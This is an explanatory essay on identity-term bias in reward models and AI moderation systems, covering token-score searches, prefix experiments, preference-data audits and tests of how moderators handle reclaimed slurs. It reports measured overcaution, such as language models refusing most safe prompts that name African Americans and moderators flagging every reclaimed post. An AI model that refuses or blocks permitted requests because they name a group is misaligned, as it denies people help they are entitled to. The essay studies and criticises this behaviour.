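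There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the researchers searched for answers with extreme scores using greedy coordinate gradient, a method that other researchers had developed to find prompts that make chatbots break their rules. It starts from a meaningless string such as "x x x" and estimates which token swaps would lower the score most. It tries some of them, keeps the best result and repeats, without changing the number of tokens. The method can also search for high scores. It isn't guaranteed to find the most extreme answer in either direction.

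The researchers ran these searches on the small Gemma model. The lowest-scoring two-token answer they report for the greatest thing ever is "pgfplots Jews", at −11.16. For the worst thing ever, it is "autogui Jews", at −11.92. Both answers begin with a piece of a software name, which could lower the score by itself, so the searches don't show how much of the penalty comes from "Jews".

Small changes also altered the result. Replacing "greatest" with "best", which means almost the same, led the search to an answer about rape and children instead. The lowest-scoring three-token answers for "greatest" and "best" were pure code, while the one for "worst" combined code with "jewish". The reported low-scoring answers of ten tokens or more were almost entirely code and contained no group names.

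### Bad answers to both questions

"Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. A learned negative association with Jewish people does not easily explain this. If the model had learned that Jews are bad, "Jews" should score low as the greatest thing and high as the worst thing, as "war" does.

The researchers separated these two patterns for single tokens. Let $b$ be a token's score as the best thing ever and $w$ its score as the worst thing ever. The difference $b - w$ is a rough measure of whether the model treats the word as good or bad. The sum $b + w$ measures how acceptable the word is as an answer to either question. Some invented scores show how the two can come apart:

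| Answer | Best ($b$) | Worst ($w$) | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | −5 | 9 | −1 |
| war | −8 | 2 | −10 | −6 |
| depends | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| a disliked group | −8 | 1 | −9 | −7 |
| an avoided group | −9 | −9 | 0 | −18 |

In the real results, the tokens with the lowest differences were words like "war", "cancer", "genocide", "slavery" and "racism". The appendix lists 20 for each of the ten models, and by our count none of the 200 refers to an ethnic group, a religion or a sexual orientation. This is good evidence against a strong negative bias toward such words, but it doesn't rule out a mild one, which wouldn't put a word in the bottom 20.

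Group names are much more common among the lowest sums. In the small Gemma model, they make up 14 of the 20 lowest, and "Jews" is the lowest of all. In the small Llama model, "homosexual" is lowest, followed by "gays" and "homosexuality". By our count, names of ethnic groups or sexual orientations appear in at least six of the ten lists, compared with three of the ten for the greatest thing alone. Christian and colleagues call this pattern "linguistic erasure". They suggest that the low scores are a hedge against words that can be fine or offensive depending on context.

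I think avoidance is a better description than hostility, but the low sums make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Calling any group of people the worst thing ever is offensive, so a good reward model should give "Jews" a very low score as an answer to that question, which lowers the sum. If the model also scores "Jews" as merely an odd answer to the other question, the word can end up at the bottom of the list even if the model doesn't generally penalize mentions of Jewish people.

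The small Gemma model's list fits this interpretation well. It also includes "Whites", "whites" and "Germans", as you would expect from a model that penalizes every answer calling a people the worst thing ever. This interpretation doesn't explain the low scores as the greatest or best thing, so those scores have to be the main evidence for avoidance.

### Odd answers and missing controls

Even those scores are hard to interpret, because "homosexuals" is a poor answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and so is "plumbers". A low score is evidence of devaluation only if equally odd answers that name no sensitive group score higher.

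The study didn't include a planned comparison of this kind, but its appendix has some accidental ones. "Pathologist" had exactly the same score as "blacks" in the small Gemma model. Pathology is a respectable job, though "pathologist" often appears in texts about disease and death. One of the large Gemma models had "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced" among its 20 lowest answers for the greatest thing. Another had "corridors", "forecasts" and "subsidiaries" among its lowest sums. A word can evidently get one of the lowest scores just because it makes no sense as an answer.

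None of these accidental controls is a neutral plural noun for people, such as "farmers" or "neighbours", which would be the closest match for "blacks" and "homosexuals". The researchers published their output for every token, so many of the missing scores are presumably already available. A fair comparison would need words about equally common in English, because Christian and colleagues also found that most of the models gave more common words higher scores. All ten did so for the "best thing" question, although the effect remained significant in only two after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the words were. "Homosexuals" is fairly rare, which could explain some of its low score.

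The scores for names of majority groups can help test whether the models treat minorities worse than other groups. In the small Gemma model, the eight lowest sums belong to "Jews", "Africans", "jewish", "Asians", "blacks", "Hispanics", "Palestinians" and "Blacks", and "whites" comes ninth. "Caucasian" is among the 20 lowest in one of the large Gemma models, along with "blacks" and "minorities". This suggests that the models penalize naming any ethnic group, and perhaps penalize naming minorities more. The lists give only the order, though, so the gap between "blacks" and "whites" could be trivial.

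Low scores for "whites" wouldn't refute the usual explanation either. If rejected responses mention white people nearly as often as Black people, as the toxic part of Civil Comments did, over-representation would penalize words for both groups. Neutral plurals are therefore the better test of whether there is a penalty at all.

The most important missing control is a test with full sentences. Lambert explains that methods in this field work with whole prompts and responses rather than individual tokens. One-word answers are presumably rare in preference data, so a reward model has to extrapolate to score them. A better test would ask a question about family and score two ordinary replies that differ only in the group name, such as "My brother is gay, and he taught me to cook" and "My brother is straight, and he taught me to cook". If the first reply consistently scored lower, the oddness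 of one-word answers couldn't explain the difference. The 2026 follow-up extended the one-word method to 54 versions of the question, which shows that its broader findings don't depend on one phrasing, but it didn't test sentences like these.

The effect on chatbots is uncertain for the same reason. No sensible chatbot would answer "homosexuals" to the original question, so a low score there does no harm. The low score matters if the same penalty applies when a user asks about the history of gay rights and a good answer has to name gay people. Training also usually limits how far a language model can drift from its starting point, and Christian and colleagues say they don't know how this limit interacts with the patterns they found.

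### An explanation nobody had counted

Christian and colleagues call it "likely" that the low scores come from over-representation in rejected examples, but they didn't count how often any group name appears in chosen and rejected responses. They say that poor documentation of training data generally makes it hard to trace a reward model's behavior to its causes.

A side result in the paper supports the idea that reward training contributes to the penalties. For the same questions, the paper also reports the probabilities that several Gemma language models gave to each token as the next word, with the logarithms for "best" and "worst" added together. The lowest tokens were odd spellings, code and foreign words, and did not include the taboo and toxic words that the reward models had scored lowest. If the penalties came entirely from pretraining, one might expect them in the language models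 too. The comparison is rough, however, because a language model gives its lowest probabilities to gibberish, which could push every real word out of the bottom 20.

Other results suggest that word counts can't be the whole explanation. The two small models were trained on the same preference data, but they penalized different groups most. Among the tokens in both vocabularies, "homosexual" scored lowest in the Llama model when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, but it wasn't among the 20 lowest in the Gemma model. "Blacks" was among the 20 lowest in the Gemma model but not in the Llama model. The preference data could still be the source of both penalties, with the base model affecting how strong each one becomes.

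Two of the large Gemma models allow a similar comparison, since both come from Skywork and have the same size and base. For the second version, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts, or about 6% of the data by our estimate. Yet the tokens with the lowest sums changed almost completely. The first version's list is mostly code and harmless words, with "synagogue" the only one related to a group. The second version's list includes "blacks", "Caucasian", "minorities" and several slurs. Skywork may have changed other things between versions, and random variation in training could also reorder the bottom of a list. Whatever the cause, these lists are not a direct record of what the preference data contains.

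Despite the general complaint about documentation, the explanation is relatively easy to test for some of the ten models. Skywork's second data set is public, and both of the small models were trained on it after earlier training on a larger mixture of open data. Anyone can therefore search at least part of their training data for pairs in which only one response contains "homosexuals" or "blacks", and count how often that response was the rejected one.

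## Reward models trained on known preference data

The token rankings came from finished reward models, so the preference data, the base model and chance could each have caused the low scores for group names. Researchers can separate these causes by training their own reward models and varying one factor at a time. Kumar and colleagues trained models on several preference collections and tested them with sentences such as "I am black." The preference data largely determined which groups the models favoured. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues varied the base model instead and found differences that remained even when the models were trained on the same preferences.

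### "I am a woman."

Four of the preference collections in the prefix experiments came from Reddit forums. In each Reddit example, someone asks for advice and two people reply, and the reply with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. The most detailed results are for a forum about legal problems, with Llama 2 7B as the base model.

This reward model takes the question and both replies, labelled 1 and 2, as input and gives the whole text a score. It then scores the text again with the replies swapped. Reply $a_1$ is preferred if the score is higher when $a_1$ comes first.

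To test for bias, the researchers made two copies of one reply $a$ and put a different short sentence, or prefix, in front of each. The win rate of prefix $p_1$ over $p_2$ is the share of cases in which its copy won. The win-rate deviation is the distance from an even split:

$$\omega = \frac{W}{N} - 0.5$$

Here $N$ is the number of distinct replies in the test, and $W$ is the number for which the copy with $p_1$ won. The researchers also put prefixes in front of two different replies, the chosen $a_1$ and the rejected $a_2$. The model's accuracy is how often it still picks the chosen one, and the accuracy deviation is the change from its accuracy without prefixes:

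$$\alpha(p_1, p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1 + a_1,\, p_2 + a_2) - \text{acc}(a_1,\, a_2)$$

Without prefixes, the legal-advice model agreed with the votes 79% of the time. We converted the published deviations into win rates for the table below. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when prefix A came before the rejected reply and prefix B before the chosen one.

| Prefix A | Prefix B | A wins | Accuracy lost |
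|---|---|---|---|
| I am a woman. | none | 98.8% | 18.0 |
| I am a man. | none | 93.0% | 3.7 |
| I am a woman. | I am a man. | 90.5% | 9.2 |
| I am black. | none | 99.4% | 15.2 |
| I am hispanic. | none | 97.1% | 11.6 |
| I am white. | none | 90.6% | 4.7 |
| I am black. | I am white. | 79.4% | 10.2 |
| I am black. | I am hispanic. | 81.9% | 1.9 |
| I am hispanic. | I am white. | 73.4% | 9.2 |

When two copies of a reply differ only in their prefix, even a tiny preference decides which one wins, so a win rate near 100% can reflect a small effect. "I am a man." beat no prefix 93% of the time, but adding it before the rejected reply lowered the model's accuracy by less than four points. "I am a woman." had a much larger effect, changing the winner in at least 18% of the pairs.

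Much of the advantage over no prefix may have nothing to do with identity, since all five sentences had it, including "I am white." Replies that open with something like "I am a lawyer" presumably do well on a legal forum, and the researchers didn't test a neutral sentence such as "I am tall." The comparisons between two identities are better evidence of identity-term bias, and they show the opposite of devaluation, with women favoured over men and black people over white people.

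Kumar and colleagues found the same preference for "I am a woman." with data from three other Reddit forums, on human resources, academic life and simple explanations. It held for every base model in this comparison. The order of the racial prefixes was less consistent, but it was usually black, hispanic, white and then no prefix. Prefixes generally mattered less on the human-resources forum, but when "I am a man." stood before the chosen reply and "I am a woman." before the rejected one, the Llama 2 7B model was right only 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

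### A different order from Anthropic's data

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless collection consists of conversations between crowdworkers and a chatbot. Reward models trained on it usually ranked the version without a prefix first. "I am white." ranked about as high as no prefix, "I am hispanic." ranked no higher than "I am white.", and "I am black." ranked last, although these results were noisy. The order for gender did not reverse, since "I am a woman." ranked at least as high as "I am a man."

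A chatbot that says "I am black." is making a strange and false claim, which could explain why text with no prefix scored best. It doesn't explain why "I am white.", which is just as false, scored higher than "I am black."

The effect was much weaker in the harmlessness part of the collection, where crowdworkers deliberately provoked offensive answers. On the full collection, prefixes changed accuracy by around 10% on average. The usual explanation would be that rejected responses mention Black people more often than chosen ones do, but in that case the effect should be strongest in the harmlessness part. This evidence against the explanation isn't decisive, because a chatbot's offensive answers presumably talk about groups in the third person, and "I am black." may not trigger whatever a model learns from them.

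### What the base model contributes

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the bias existed before preference training by asking the base models which of two responses was better and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The base models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, a Google model, strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models had similar preferences, with "I am black." and "I am a woman." ranked highest. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

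Christian and colleagues came to a different conclusion using the one-word answers from their token rankings. They compared how reward models ranked words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "friends") as answers to questions about the greatest and the worst thing ever. Among ten open reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower for the positive questions than those built on Gemma did. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

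The same difference exists in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To find the words that best distinguish two language models, the researchers computed, for each possible next token,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the Gemma model gives the token and $q$ the probability from the Llama model. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models. Multiplying by the average probability keeps out gibberish that neither model would write. It also keeps out words like "homosexuals", which neither model would plausibly give as an answer to this question, so the formula can't trace the low scores of group names.

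The controlled runs trained both base models on the same preference data. More data narrowed the gap, and using pairs from Skywork or from another collection made little difference. Two existing reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These were apparently the two small models that had ranked "blacks" and "homosexuals" near the bottom. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this method may also preserve its preferences.

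The study measured agency and communion words, not group names. While the Gemma-based model trained on Skywork's data, "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" were among the words that fell furthest in its ranking. Part of the penalty for "blacks" might therefore apply to any plural noun for people, although "families" rose in the Llama-based model. We also lack a comparison of the low scores of "blacks" and "homosexuals" with those of neutral nouns for people, and the study doesn't report how low "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" ended up.

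### How both findings can hold

The models in the prefix experiments favoured the same groups, but how strongly they did so evidently still depended on the base model. On the legal-advice data, the gender prefixes changed accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points with Llama 2 7B and 13.9 points with GPT-J, an older model of similar size.

(Kumar and colleagues also suggest that larger models resist the prefixes better, because Llama 2 13B had lower deviations than the 7B version. That is true of its win rates. Its accuracy deviations were slightly higher, at 5.8 points for gender and 7.7 for race, against 5.3 and 5.4.)

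The two studies also tested different kinds of text. The prefix experiments used full replies from the forums the models were trained on, while the other study used one-word answers, which are unlike almost anything in preference data. Training sets a model's scores for text that resembles the training examples, but the base model should retain more influence over scores for other text.

The one-word reward model shows why some words should keep more of that influence than others. Suppose two base models start with different weights for a word, and training nudges the weight a little after each pair in which only one response contains it. Let $p$ be the share of those pairs that the response with the word wins, $\eta$ the size of the nudges and $g_0$ the starting gap between the two weights. Close to the final weight, the gap after $n$ such pairs is roughly

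$$g_n \approx g_0\, e^{-\eta\, p(1-p)\, n}$$

If every 1,000 one-sided pairs halve the gap, 10,000 pairs leave 0.1% of it and 100 pairs leave 93% (our arithmetic). First-person openings like "I am a" are probably common in Reddit replies, so even 10,000 or so training examples per forum might be enough to close the gap between the base models. A rare group name could keep most of its starting weight after far more training.

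This simple model predicts that the gap between Llama and Gemma would keep shrinking, but in the run on Skywork's 77,000 pairs the gap levelled off partway through. One possible reason is that a pair has little influence on training once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. If the network can rank most pairs that way using other clues, its scores for single words would then change little. Christian and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, a training method that makes only limited changes to the base model's weights and so may preserve more of its preferences.

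For identity terms, I therefore expect the preference data to matter most for common words in ordinary sentences, and the base model to matter most for rare words in odd contexts, like "homosexuals" as a one-word answer. That would fit the finding that two small models trained on the same preferences differed in which groups they penalized most. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps and released the saved models, so anyone can check this without new training runs by looking up how the scores for "gay" or "Muslim" changed.

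### Random prefixes as a remedy

Kumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding training data. They made three extra copies of each pair of responses, put randomly chosen prefixes in front of the responses, and kept the original preference. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the original and extra pairs together.

The derivation for a single word shows why this should work. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 original pairs have "I am a woman." in only one response, and that this response wins 80 times. The fitted weight is then $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. Three extra copies of each pair add 30,000 pairs. If the researchers draw each prefix independently from "I am a woman.", "I am a man." and nothing, about 13,300 of the new pairs have "I am a woman." on one side only. The prefixes are random, so the response with "I am a woman." wins about half of those pairs. Its overall win rate falls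 from 80% to 50.2%, and the weight falls from 1.4 to about 0.01 (our arithmetic).

The accuracy deviations fell substantially, and "I am a woman." and "I am a man." won about equally often. Race prefixes gave similar results. Accuracy on the original data stayed close to that of the ordinary reward model.

The retrained models clearly preferred text without a prefix to text that began with any of the sentences. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise irrelevant information. But the random copies should have balanced "no prefix" as well, so I suspect the preference is real but very small. A win rate would make even a tiny preference look strong, and the small accuracy deviations suggest that the preference rarely changed which response won.

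Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa, though training with the matching prefixes reduced it more. This is a better result than that of Garg and colleagues, whose classifier improved only slightly on terms left out of the training swaps. However, the race and gender prefixes have the same form and position, so a model could learn to ignore a short opening sentence that begins with "I am" and still penalize "gay" in the middle of a paragraph.

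The remedy also assumes that the prefix shouldn't affect which response people prefer. That is reasonable for a question about a rental contract, but if someone asks what it's like to be the only Black student in a department, the prefix "I am black." gives the reader useful information about the reply.

### What an audit of Anthropic's data counted

None of this shows what in the preference data causes the bias. The closest thing to a word count is in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the helpful-and-harmless collection by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024). They searched the collection for the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues had listed for the Wikipedia classifier. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part.

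But they counted the words in the prompts, not in the responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so in the one-word reward model a word in the prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the weight, so we can't tell from these counts whether responses that contain "Muslim" tend to lose.

They do suggest another way in which a model could learn to treat group names badly. The researchers read 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness part and sorted them into three types:

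- 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had presumably chosen them because the alternative was worse.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the chatbot said it didn't understand or repeated the question.
- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.

If prompts that mention Muslims are often attempts to provoke the chatbot, and the preferred answer is often evasive, a reward model can learn to prefer evasive answers whenever a prompt mentions Muslims. It could do this without scoring a response lower for containing the word "Muslim".

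To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every example whose prompt contained one of the identity terms, about 4% of the training data. They then trained three older language models on the full and the filtered data with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the models refused to answer prompts from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that tests for excessive caution:

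| Model | Safe, full data | Safe, filtered | Unsafe, full data | Unsafe, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The researchers also wrote safe prompts that differed only in the group they named. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the prompts naming African Americans and 88% of those naming Hispanic people, but only 20% of those using "older" and 30% of those using "young". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

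This is the closest equivalent for preference data of the experiment that added Wikipedia passages, and it supports the same conclusion. But it lacks a control that removed the same number of examples at random. If most of the removed examples came from the harmlessness part, that part shrank by up to 16% (our arithmetic), which could make a model refuse fewer prompts of every kind. All three models refused fewer unsafe prompts after filtering. The experiment also measured the behaviour of language models, so it provides no direct evidence about a reward model's scores.

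*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected responses in the same collection on other features, namely length, toxicity, tone and refusals. Chosen responses were slightly longer, averaging 956 characters against 940, and slightly more positive in tone. Refusals were about equally common in both, at 72% to 73%. That rate is implausibly high for a collection made up mostly of ordinary requests for help, so the method probably counted many responses that weren't refusals. If refusals really are balanced overall, the idea that responses with group names lose because refusals omit those names requires refusals to win more often when the prompt is about a group.

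Nobody seems to have published a count of identity terms in the chosen and rejected responses of any preference dataset. If only one response in each pair contains a given word, and that response is chosen 40% of the time, about 100 such pairs are enough to distinguish that rate from 50% with reasonable confidence (our estimate, using two standard errors).

### When the prompt names the group

Users sometimes mention their own race or gender, and a reward model's scores can change when they do. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model built on Qwen3 8B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in "black" and "white" or in "female" and "male", and kept those where the answer should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. They then scored the same response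 under both prompts in each pair.

On average, a response scored 0.24 points higher under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one, and 0.24 points higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one. The "white" prompt gave the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the "male" prompt in 74%.

Most of this apparent bias does no harm in training. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 points to every response to the "white" prompt doesn't change the comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss also compares responses to the same prompt, so the reward model can't have learned this bonus directly from preference data. The bonus must be left over from pretraining or be a side effect of what the model learned about other things.

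A smaller part of the difference matters because it rewards a language model for answering the two groups differently even when the group is irrelevant. Under the "white" prompt, responses that a language model had written for that prompt gained 0.33 points, while responses written for the "black" prompt gained 0.15. Half the gap between these gains, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the response to the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15 points.

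The experiments suggest that language models learn to do so. The researchers fine-tuned a small model only on conversations that didn't mention people, then trained it on the paired prompts. With ordinary GRPO, the model became more helpful but less even-handed, and it ended with the largest gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions. Three language models acting as judges also gave it the lowest scores for keeping its advice, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities the same across groups, and for avoiding needless comments about race or gender.

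The most successful remedy left the reward model alone and changed how the language model learned from it. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the responses to them, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\tau$ a set of rules that swaps words such as "he" and "she" or "black" and "white". The remedy penalizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

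The penalty takes the answers written for a man, changes the pronouns, and checks whether they score as well for a woman as the answers written for her. Both scores in each bracket use the same prompt, so any bonus for the prompt cancels out. With this penalty, the language model got the best scores from the judges and was about as helpful as with ordinary training, but it still became less even-handed than it had been at the start. The word swaps cover only two races and two genders, and they don't change names or other clues to identity.

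### Tests of dialects and academic fields

Scores for different prompts share no common scale, which is a serious problem for the group-fairness benchmark by Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They gave eight reward models 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, with a prompt asking for an abstract that fits the title. They reasoned that a fair model should give each field the same average score because experts wrote all the abstracts, but none of the eight models did.

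The "groups" here are academic fields, which stand in for people's occupations, and the test contains no controlled identity terms. Each abstract also has its own prompt, so the loss does not push a reward model to score the fields equally. To compare models, Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between fields by the average score, which makes the result depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's preferences unchanged but lowers that figure to 9% (our arithmetic).

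*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures whose answers to opinion surveys a reward model's scores most resemble. The scores matched some demographic groups' answers more closely than others, and the ranking of groups was similar across reward models. This measure doesn't test how the models score the groups' names.

A reward model can penalize the way a group writes even when the text doesn't name the group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They translated the texts into African American English using rules that linguists and native speakers had checked. All 17 models matched the original preferences less often after the translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

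The models also scored the translated responses 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the originals, a moderate to large difference. But this may partly be a penalty for awkward text, since reviewers rated the naturalness of one set of translation rules at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American English higher. Those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

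Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American English in preference data, and they confirmed the shortage with an automatic dialect classifier. The usual explanation is that a word or dialect is over-represented in rejected responses, which should lower its score. A shortage should instead make the score less reliable, so it could be too high or too low.

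Mire and colleagues also found that when a prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored a response in White Mainstream English higher than the same response in African American English. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

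## Language models as moderators in 2026

### A policy in the prompt

A classifier like Perspective learns what counts as toxic from labelled examples. A site that disagrees with it about reclaimed slurs can move the threshold, but that also changes the decisions on every other kind of comment. A language model can instead read a written policy together with the post. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, estimates whether a post violates the policy in its prompt by comparing how strongly it leans towards the answers "Yes" and "No". If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw values for the two answers, the simplest version of the score is

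$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. To change the rules, a site edits a paragraph of text, and nobody has to relabel or retrain anything.

Editing a moderation policy doesn't change the model's weights. If the model learned in training to associate a word with abuse, that association remains under the new policy and may outweigh a sentence saying that the word is sometimes fine.

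### The end of Perspective

The closure of Perspective has made this question more urgent. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, users who asked about a replacement were advised to use general language models.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 papers that used or studied it. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements in those papers. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic,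 which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. If a study found less bias in Perspective than an earlier one did, the model might have improved, or it might just have given lower scores to everything.

Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets to preserve some of the record. They doubt that the available replacements solve the problem. The model behind OpenAI's free moderation service may change while the service's name stays the same. With models that read a policy, results can also change with the prompt, because whoever writes it defines what counts as harmful, and developers track versions of prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

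They also want a successor to consider who is speaking, who the target is and the earlier conversation. That would help with reclaimed slurs but, as they acknowledge, it requires more personal data about the people a leak would harm most.

### Nine systems and 300 posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audits how language models handle reclaimed slurs. It reuses the 300 posts that members of the targeted communities annotated for the IYKYK study. A post counted as reclaimed if most annotators, assuming its author belonged to the group, saw pride or camaraderie in it. About 59% of the posts met this standard, and the rest counted as derogatory.

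The researchers tested four moderation models, with Perspective for comparison. These systems produce different kinds of output, so the researchers had to decide what would count as calling a post derogatory:

| System | Developer | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Google | Probability that the post violates a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Safe or unsafe, with one of 14 hazard categories | Unsafe |
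| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Whether a user's request is harmful, and two judgements about the chatbot's reply | Harmful request |
| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | Scores for categories such as hate and harassment | The label it gave when asked |
| Perspective | Jigsaw | Identity-attack score | Above 0.7 |

They also asked four general-purpose models to label each post: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the paper calls WildChat.

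The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts to which the model and the majority of annotators gave the same label. $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own label proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it.

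WildGuard's results show how this works. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, and its accuracy was 0.37. About 111 of its 300 labels must therefore have been right, all of them on derogatory posts. That means it called about 96% of the posts derogatory, compared with 41% for the annotators' majority. The chance level is $0.96 \times 0.41 + 0.04 \times 0.59 \approx 0.417$, which gives

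$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.37 - 0.417}{1 - 0.417} \approx -0.08$$

(our own arithmetic). If WildGuard had called every single post derogatory, its kappa would have been exactly 0.

Across the three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was Llama 3's 0.04. We estimate that kappa has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 posts per slur, so the small negative values are hard to distinguish from zero. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation.

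Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates even when annotators considered the slur reclaimed, and it nearly always gave hate as the reason. Its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. As Chance and Chang point out, a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't meet that definition. The written policy was reasonable, but the model evidently didn't apply it to many of these posts.

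### How well could any model have done?

The IYKYK annotators themselves agreed little more than they would have by chance. This limits how closely any model could match their majority.

A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea of the limit. If $k$ annotators judge each post and the agreement between individuals is $\alpha$, the average verdicts of two separate panels of that size should correlate at about

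$$R = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

The table applies it to the published alphas for the type of reclamation (the last row is our own arithmetic):

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Expected correlation between two panels | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

The average verdicts of six other Black annotators on the posts with the n-word would have resembled the first panel's only weakly. Kappas between the two panels' majority votes would probably be lower still, because a majority vote treats four votes out of six the same as six. The estimate is rough because the alphas treat pride and camaraderie as separate answers, while Chance and Chang merged them. But it suggests that a kappa of 0.1 or 0.2 on the n-word might be about what another panel from the same community would achieve.

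Chance and Chang suggest that the models do worst on the n-word because AI systems are least able to recognise the language of Black communities, although they say that their results can't establish the cause. The models also did better on slurs where the annotators agreed more, with agreement highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Noisy labels could produce the same pattern in a model with no racial bias, but they wouldn't explain why WildGuard flagged 100% of the reclaimed posts.

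The two labels also don't cover posts that are neither reclaimed nor derogatory. An annotator who read a post about an actual dog, or about cigarettes in the British sense, would presumably have answered "neither" to the question about reclamation. The audit would then have counted the post as derogatory and marked a model wrong if it found no insult.

### Telling a model that reclaimed slurs are allowed

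Chance and Chang next tested whether steering, their term for giving a model better instructions, would help. For ShieldGemma, they compared the standard hate speech policy, which lists racial slurs as a violation, with the same policy plus a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

Steering raised ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. (F1 combines precision and recall, as in the MultiPRIDE contest.) But the model's estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The unsteered model had flagged too many reclaimed posts, and most posts were reclaimed, so a general drop in scores was enough to raise F1. The drop also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

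The gain looks even less impressive next to a program that labels all 300 posts as reclaimed. That program would find every reclaimed post and be right 59% of the time, for an F1 of 0.74 (our calculation) and a kappa of 0.

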